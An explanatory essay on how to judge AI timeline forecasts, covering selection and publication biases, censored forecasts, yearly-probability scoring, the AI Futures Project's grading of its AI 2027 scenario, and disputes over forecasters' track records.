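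Jessica Taylor posts a list of AI predictions every year on the online forum LessWrong. According to *2023 in AI predictions*, Taylor sets an email reminder for the due date after seeing a prediction, and the list comes mostly from these reminders. *2025 in AI predictions* describes its entries as a convenience sample and favors specific, near-term claims because they can be checked sooner.

In the later post, Taylor grades 12 predictions about 2025, judging one correct, one partly correct, and ten false, mostly false or likely false. Ten of the 12 had predicted an advance in AI or a large effect from it, and none of these was clearly right. For example, Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Someone else expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best result was 37.2%. The other two predictions were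 about AI's limits. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four tasks on a list he had agreed on with another forecaster. Taylor wrongly expected AI to keep failing at some word puzzles that people find easy.

Taylor concludes that these predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive near-term AI. The warning is justified, because the median forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue in AI Digest's survey for the same year were all much too low.

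Predictions with short deadlines don't always fail. The 2025 post includes Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. It was probably right, since METR had already estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours in March.

A reader of the 2023 list complained that it left out people with long timelines. Taylor agreed that there was a selection effect, explaining that long timelines had seemed like the default view and so hadn't stood out. In response, Taylor added more sceptics, who account for all five entries dated 2043 or later. The list now has 22 entries, 12 of them dated 2028 or earlier. The 2025 post also leans towards early dates, with 53 of its 73 predictions about later years dated 2030 or earlier.

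Another collector, commenting on *Timelines to transformative AI*, describes starting with well-known people, noticing that the sample leaned heavily towards short timelines, and then seeking out the economist Robin Hanson, who expects human-level AI to take centuries. Adding him is better than leaving the sample as it was, but the collector still has to decide how many sceptics make a fair balance.

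### Why early dates are easier to find

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, published in 2015 by the research group AI Impacts, points out that people seldom state what they think everyone believes, and that those who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to talk about it than those who expect it in a century. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will write about something else, and nobody will record them as having made a prediction.

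People who collect predictions can also overlook obvious ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has a bet with Mitchell Kapor about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. An early dataset of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which have less of this bias because most people who agree to take part answer whatever they are asked. It estimated, very roughly, that the median public statement predicted human-level AI less than a decade earlier than the surveys did.

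The choice of experts may matter more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field. Researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. These two groups made 29 of the 41 public statements since 2000 in the data, so their optimism affects the overall picture. AI Impacts acknowledges that they may also know more than other people, in which case their earlier dates would partly reflect that knowledge.

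These comparisons use an edited version of the dataset that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median if the source was a survey. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

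This method left out some sceptics. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the same data, that many people in the early days of computing said AI was impossible, but they don't appear on his chart because they gave no date. The method also counted a survey as one prediction, however many people answered it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972, in which most respondents thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more. Armstrong's method would give the whole poll the same weight as a single enthusiast's remark.

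People who predict often are counted more than once. Kurzweil and at least four others appear repeatedly in the dataset. Sotala checked 65 of the predictions and found that 31 (48%) put AI within the predictor's own lifetime. Keeping only each person's earliest prediction left 46, of which 19 (41%) did. The difference is small, but it suggests that the people who repeated themselves leaned towards earlier dates. Taylor's 2025 post has two entries each for Musk, Marcus, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Someone who says "next year" every year can add a failure to such a list annually, decades before a single prediction of "2060" could fail.

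The best-known finding from Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that Armstrong and Sotala thought a spreadsheet column recorded whether the person making a prediction was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. They agreed. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of AGI researchers had put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism. The groups are small, but their predictions do differ in the regrouped data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still quote the original finding without the correction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation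 RAND.

### Forecasts that can't fail yet

By 2012, the predicted dates had passed for 15 of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 timelines. All 15 were necessarily wrong, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. The other 80 were censored forecasts, meaning that it was too early to tell whether they were right.

Censoring affects early and late dates differently. A forecast of human-level AI by the end of 2026 will have failed on 1 January 2027 if it hasn't arrived. A forecast that it will arrive in 2050 can't fail before then unless it arrives early. Until human-level AI arrives, a list of checked forecasts will consist mostly of failed short timelines, whether the true arrival date is 2030 or 2130.

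Suppose four people predict that AI will arrive in 2025, 2028, 2045 and 2060, respectively. At the end of 2029, AI still hasn't arrived, so a reviewer reports that two forecasts have failed and two are still open. If AI then arrives in 2030, the failed forecasts were off by five and two years, and the open ones by 15 and 30 years.

A forecast that gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain year should be counted differently from a prediction that it will happen by then. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That forecast will score the same whether or not AGI arrives by then, so a reviewer who marks it "false" in 2029 would be misreading it.

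Grading only the predictions whose deadlines have passed works well for a personal review, but it doesn't solve this problem for a collection of timelines, because it leaves only the short ones to grade.

### Asking everyone about every year

The remedy is to ask every forecaster, including sceptics, for the probability that AI will arrive in each year if it hasn't arrived before then, and to score all the answers. Even forecasts that AI will arrive in 2050 can then start being tested before 2050.

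Suppose that every year a sceptic gives a 2% chance of an AI advance and an enthusiast gives 20%. To compare them, a reviewer takes the probability each gave to what happened that year, divides one by the other, and multiplies the ratios across years.

| Year | What happens | Sceptic's probability of that | Enthusiast's probability of that | Running odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No arrival | 98% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 for the sceptic |
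| 2 | No arrival | 98% | 80% | 1.5 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 3 | No arrival | 98% | 80% | 1.8 to 1 for the sceptic |
| 4 | Arrival | 2% | 20% | 5.4 to 1 for the enthusiast |

In symbols, the odds for the sceptic after three quiet years, and then after arrival in the fourth, are

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.80}\right)^3 \approx 1.84, \qquad 1.84 \times \frac{0.02}{0.20} \approx 0.18.$$

A reader who trusted both forecasters equally at the start should therefore favour the sceptic only slightly after three years, and favour the enthusiast by about 5 to 1 after the fourth. If the reader simply counted correct calls, the sceptic would lead 3–0 after three years and 3–1 after four.

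A sceptic who predicts that nothing will happen in a given year will usually be right, even if the enthusiast's 20% annual estimate is correct. At 20%, four years in five are quiet, and the chance of three quiet years in a row is 51%. If the sceptic's 2% is correct, that chance is 94%. Three quiet years are fairly likely on either view, so they are only weak evidence of who is right.

Brier scores can greatly exaggerate the importance of the sceptic's lead. After three quiet years, the sceptic averages 0.0004 and the enthusiast 0.04, a hundredfold difference, although the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.8 to 1. After the arrival, their averages are 0.24 and 0.19, which puts the enthusiast ahead.

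The sceptic can still win in the long run. It takes 12 years without AI arriving to outweigh the tenfold penalty for its arrival, so if AI arrived in year 13, the sceptic would rightly still be slightly ahead.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives a more extreme case. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year will take 50 years on average to occur, and until then anyone who says roughly 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2%. Even after the catastrophe, their Brier scores may barely differ. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the squared errors add up to 1.00 for a forecaster who always said 0% and 0.98 for one who always said 2%. The logarithmic score is more useful here because it gives an infinite penalty to the forecaster who said 0%. Sempere also notes that some of the most important questions about AI won't resolve until it is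 too late to act on the answer.

Many forecasters give the probability of arrival by certain dates instead of in each year. If $F_t$ is the probability of arrival by the end of period $t$, the chance of arrival during that period, given no arrival before it, is

$$\frac{F_t - F_{t-1}}{1 - F_{t-1}}.$$

Someone who gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2030 is implying a chance of 0.20/0.90, or about 22%, for 2028 to 2030 if there has been no arrival before then. Without this conversion, a reviewer using the logarithmic score would count the same event twice, since an arrival in 2026 would settle both original questions.

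One large panel already works roughly this way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one question asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median for 2040 was 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter only 30%. Because everyone had to answer, the panel recorded the doubters' forecasts too. When AI solved such a problem in September 2026, a forecast of 81% for 2040 had a squared error of 0.04, and a forecast of 30% had one of 0.49. The 2027 forecasts will be the better test, because that question would soon have resolved either way.

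Asking everyone still leaves some bias, because the organisers choose the panel and the form of the question can change the answers. AI Impacts found modest evidence that people give later forecasts when asked how likely an event is by a given year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. Everyone in a comparison should therefore answer the same kind of question and use the same definition of AI's arrival. Taylor warns that "AGI" is becoming less useful as a term.

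### Early or wrong?

One of the failed predictions on Taylor's list came from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models, such as o3, would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a little over eight months after the deadline.

On a strict reading, the forecast failed and has a squared error of 0.36. The crowd did much better. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), a Metaculus question with 73 forecasters, had a median forecast of 1% for a solution before July 2025. Doubling that to 2% to cover the whole year gives a squared error of 0.0004.

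The best argument for strict deadlines is that the date is the main content of a timeline. Hardly anyone disputed that AI might eventually solve a famous problem, and McLau's forecast was interesting because it said 2025. People who plan around a date can also lose money or opportunities if the event comes late. And if reviewers forgive lateness, a forecaster can keep renewing a prediction and claim to have been merely early if the event ever happens. Musk, for example, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human the next year, and in 2025 that superintelligence might come that year and would come "next year for sure". Forgiving lateness would also excuse all 15 of the failed timelines in Armstrong and Sotala's data, most of which date from before the late 1980s.

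The argument for partial credit is that marking a forecast "false" treats an error of eight months like an error of 30 years. The AI researchers' median date for such a solution was about 2054, which was off by nearly 28 years. McLau's forecast would have misled readers much less about how fast AI mathematics was improving. Daniel Jeffries, who writes about the future of technology, makes a more general version of this point in *Nine Big Predictions for AI in 2024*. He says he has often been right about a development but wrong about its date by a few years or even a decade. That skill may be useful for deciding what to work on, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether human-level AI will come in 2028 or 2038.

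Yearly probabilities would settle much of this dispute, because a forecaster would lose credit for a year without a solution and have a chance to gain credit in the next. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, or about 6% a year from the question's opening. If McLau had given 60% for 2025 and 60% again for 2026, the crowd would have led by a little over 2 to 1 after the first year, and McLau would have led by about 4 to 1 after a solution in the second. If McLau had given only 2% for 2026, the crowd would have finished ahead by about 7 to 1. Nobody knows which is closer to what McLau believed, since the published forecast covered only one year. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the crowd, because its question required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

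When a forecaster gives only a date, a reviewer can report both the verdict and the size of the miss. Taylor did this for a prediction that a model as good as o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. The verdict was "False, but close", because a comparable model came out one quarter late. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code could have a similar note, at least for code at Anthropic. Taylor graded it simply as false, partly because Taylor considers lines of code the wrong measure.

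The size of an error is more informative when compared with the length of the forecast. An eight-month error is large for a prediction about the following year but tiny for one made 20 years ahead. If the predicted date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the reviewer can give only a minimum error. A forecast of human-level AI by the end of 2025 was already more than 11 months too early at the start of December 2026, and the error will keep growing until human-level AI arrives.

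## What does a near-term record say about when advanced AI will arrive?

Readers often judge a timeline by how well its author forecast something closer. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Someone forecast the last year of AI progress well.
2. The good score came from skill, not from luck or easy questions.
3. The same skill works for events ten or twenty years away.
4. That person's timeline therefore deserves more trust.

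Baselines, corrections for difficulty and larger samples all help with step 2, but very little data supports step 3. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, made up to ten years ahead. The correlation between a forecast's range and its Brier score was 0.02 on one site and −0.02 on the other. On any one question, later forecasts were generally more accurate, so the overall correlations are probably near zero partly because users asked easier questions about distant dates. niplav knew of no large set of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

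Even if skill at near-term forecasting doesn't carry over to long-term forecasting, near-term results can be evidence about timelines if people with different timelines expected different results. Suppose people with short timelines gave a benchmark result a 60% chance and people with long timelines gave it 50%. If the result occurs, the odds of short timelines relative to long ones rise by a factor of 1.2. If both groups had given it 60%, the odds would not change, however accurate their forecasts were.

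### How AI 2027 got its 65%

The AI Futures Project uses near-term results in this second way. In AI 2027, the scenario it published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The project calls the period between these two milestones takeoff. In February 2026, it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The project's method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and shift the later dates to match.

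The project estimated a pace of progress for each quantity, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, rose from $300 billion at publication to $500 billion about six months later. Companies in the scenario reached $500 billion in June 2025, after two or three months, so the pace was between a third and a half. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave the project's figure as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

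| Quantity | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Overall, the project put the pace at roughly 65%. To turn this into new dates, a reader can stretch the time since publication:

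$$\text{new date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{months from April 2025 to the scenario's date}}{\text{pace}}$$

Takeoff in the scenario begins about 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and mid-2029, which agrees with the project's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and including this in its model moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

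The calculation assumes that the later part of the scenario will slip in the same proportion as the earlier part. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and another of a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. This seems right, since all the graded predictions concern the ordinary part, which many people who doubt the leap would also have expected.

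### Which items went into the average

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the seven computing predictions averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58% for a 75% mean.

The project prefers categories because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a sensible reason, but the choice greatly affects the dates, which are calculated here without the allowance for slower growth.

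| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Single predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Single predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The result for an individual item also depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability instead of 50%, moved at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model. But the project had shared a graph with a steeper curve, which contained an error, and the pace against that curve was 66%. Outside readers could judge only that graph. In 2025 a LessWrong user, tdko, noted that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, and called this strong evidence against the model. Correcting an error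 is legitimate, but a forecaster who picks the trajectory after the outcome has more freedom than one who is held to the published graph.

The starting point matters more for SWE-bench Verified. The project measured from 72%, so the record rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted. According to tdko, the record was about 64% at publication, and from there it rose by half of the 21 points needed to reach the prediction.

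The scenario looks far less accurate under a different measure of task length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as those in the companies' data. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were also 33 and 41 times as long, so the scenario's horizons were only about three times as long as the benchmark's. The rest of the discrepancy comes from the gap between benchmark tasks and messy real work, which a grade based on benchmarks leaves out.

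The most disputed item was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% concealed its score of only 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that uplift had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point than the project had believed in April 2025. An invented example shows how this produces a low score. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, and later evidence puts the true figures at 1.05 and 1.35. Uplift rose by the predicted 0.3, but it ended only 0.05 above the scenario's starting value, which is 17% of the predicted increase.

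Lifland described the same figure as a pace "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a score of 83%. That was probably a slip, since he also called the number low. Replying to readers of its grading post, AI Futures Project said the item was arguably graded too harshly, because it wrote the scenario before the release of a METR trial that found developers worked more slowly with AI tools. Even so, a lower starting level leaves more progress to make, so it should still push the expected date back.

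The project also judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, without counting them. They include the passage about training methods that was already true at publication, and a claim that companies would update their models "frequently", a term that a reader pointed out was undefined. Others could fail, such as the scenario's prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The project estimated the real gap at zero to two months.

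A pace below 100% did not surprise the AI 2027 team. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median for the start of takeoff had already moved to 2028. Reaching the scenario's 21-month milestone a year late would take 33 months, a pace of 64%, so the result of 65% was almost exactly what his median implied.

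### What happened to the authors' timelines

When the grade came out, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The milestone was AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

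By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. The authors had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so this figure covered a different set of predictions from the earlier one. Removing the poor SWE-bench result would tend to raise the average, while removing the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, would tend to lower it. The biggest miss was now a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which had not moved. AI seemed more prominent to the authors than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure.

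Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% would bring coding automation in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% in early 2028. He then moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the grading. The small change suggests that he gave the grade little weight, even though he had done the grading himself. He relied mainly on a model that extrapolated uplift, revenue and time horizons.

A much larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

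The forecasters all now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Being five months ahead after 19 months means a pace of about 126%. In February, the closely related uplift item had scored 17%, so nothing in the February average pointed to the development that most changed its authors' minds. Still, simply converting 65% into a date gives late 2027, which is closer to their present view than their own medians were at the time. But their present view is another forecast, so it can't show which of the earlier ones was right. It also depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range. METR would not have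 been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate that research, but expect the next step to be slow because AI will need data from other fields. Evidence about when AI research will be automated therefore can't settle the disagreement about how long the next step will take. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, raises a similar doubt about people who have predicted AI capabilities well, because politics and the economy will increasingly shape what happens and these people have been much worse at predicting both.

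### Do people with short timelines forecast better?

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. Epoch AI found that the later group was only slightly more accurate, with a mean benchmark score of +0.059 compared with −0.014 for the early group. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. This was a weak test of short against long timelines because few respondents had long timelines. Half of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four in five of the later group expected it in the 2030s.

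The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a wider range of views. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 forecasting questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and try to persuade one another. In 2025 it scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

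| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results favour the experts by between about 2 to 1 and about 65 to 1, depending on how far the results shared a cause. The experts were therefore better guides to AI progress, and they also thought AGI more likely to come soon. They gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

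Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology, where climate experts were even more over-optimistic than superforecasters. Climate experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

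The Institute then divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is limited evidence that near-term skill is irrelevant to AI timelines, because the comparison covered long-run risks rather than arrival dates, and the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Individual participants also failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the trend, so the scores may have reflected little skill.

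Todd found a pattern like the tournament's in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected to take six months generally took six to 18. Together with the tournament, this is fairly good evidence against people who expected AI to improve slowly. It is much less useful for judging between someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and someone who expects rapid benchmark gains but no human-level AI until 2045.

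### Same benchmarks, different dates

Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, had the second kind of disagreement. Epoch AI reports that they expected similar progress on benchmarks, but Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil publicly argued that it was decades away. They differed over how much that progress means.

A timeline combines at least two estimates, when AI will master the available tests and how long the remaining work will take. If two people both expect AI to master the tests by 2028, but one allows three more years and the other allows 25, their timelines are 2031 and 2053. Every benchmark result until 2028 can match both forecasts perfectly without changing the odds between them.

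Questions about AI's practical usefulness should better distinguish short timelines from long ones. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is a partial counterexample, since it grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, much faster than the survey's respondents expected. Naam's data on tasks inside AI companies support Patel's view.

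The blog Second Thoughts wrote that the explosive and slower views of AI do not diverge in their predictions until very advanced AI exists. Lifland replied that plenty of evidence would arrive before then, though people would need to interpret it carefully, and the blog changed its claim to say that the views do not diverge "much". A reviewer can make this disagreement easier to resolve by asking both sides for probabilities on the same questions and keeping the questions on which their answers differ.

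### Taking credit when Metaculus moves

Some people claim a good record on timelines because a crowd's forecast has moved towards their view. In April and May 2022, Metaculus's forecast date for a weak form of AGI moved earlier twice, by about five years each time. The second move followed DeepMind's release of Gato, a single system that could play games and handle language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned about AI, wrote of watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" years after he had.

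In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky had published no distribution of his own to compare with Metaculus's. The essay argued that a forecasting record needs predictions registered in advance, wording clear enough that people agree on the outcome, numerical probabilities, and enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. It compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit for each fall in the market.

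Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. After the first move he had asked what the forecast would look like in three more years, which implied a further move, and one came within a month. Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the Metaculus forecast had not moved again, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, thought the prediction was too easy to deserve credit, because such a volatile date was almost certain to move five years earlier at some point in three years. For example, artifex gave an 80% chance that the date on Metaculus's separate question about general AI would drop by five years within three years. That date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and later to 2038, moving at least five years in each direction.

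Yudkowsky's complaint rests on a sound principle. If forecasters give AGI by 2040 a 40% chance but expect, on average, to say 50% next year, they should say 50% now. A crowd whose forecasts move in a predictable direction is therefore making a mistake. But two moves in the same direction don't show that the direction was predictable, and news can justify a large change. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, said he had doubted whether anyone would bother to combine games and language in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

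Kokotajlo defended part of Yudkowsky's position, arguing that Gato only combined published methods and that the Metaculus forecast should have moved sooner. He thought his own AGI forecasts were better than Metaculus's, but said that he had little track record and that outsiders could reasonably defer to the crowd. Rob Bensinger also defended Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's view deserved a little credit even without a full probability distribution, because Yudkowsky had said publicly that his median was well before 2050.

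Others replied that short-range questions can't test long-range judgement. Jotto999 accepted that well-calibrated forecasters might do no better than chance over 30 years, but thought that people badly calibrated over three years could easily do worse. On that view, a bad near-term record is a reason to be cautious about a forecaster's timeline, even if a good one proves little.

Yudkowsky had one prediction that met most of the essay's conditions. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had bet on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise, and said they had struggled to find a bet closer to their main disagreements.
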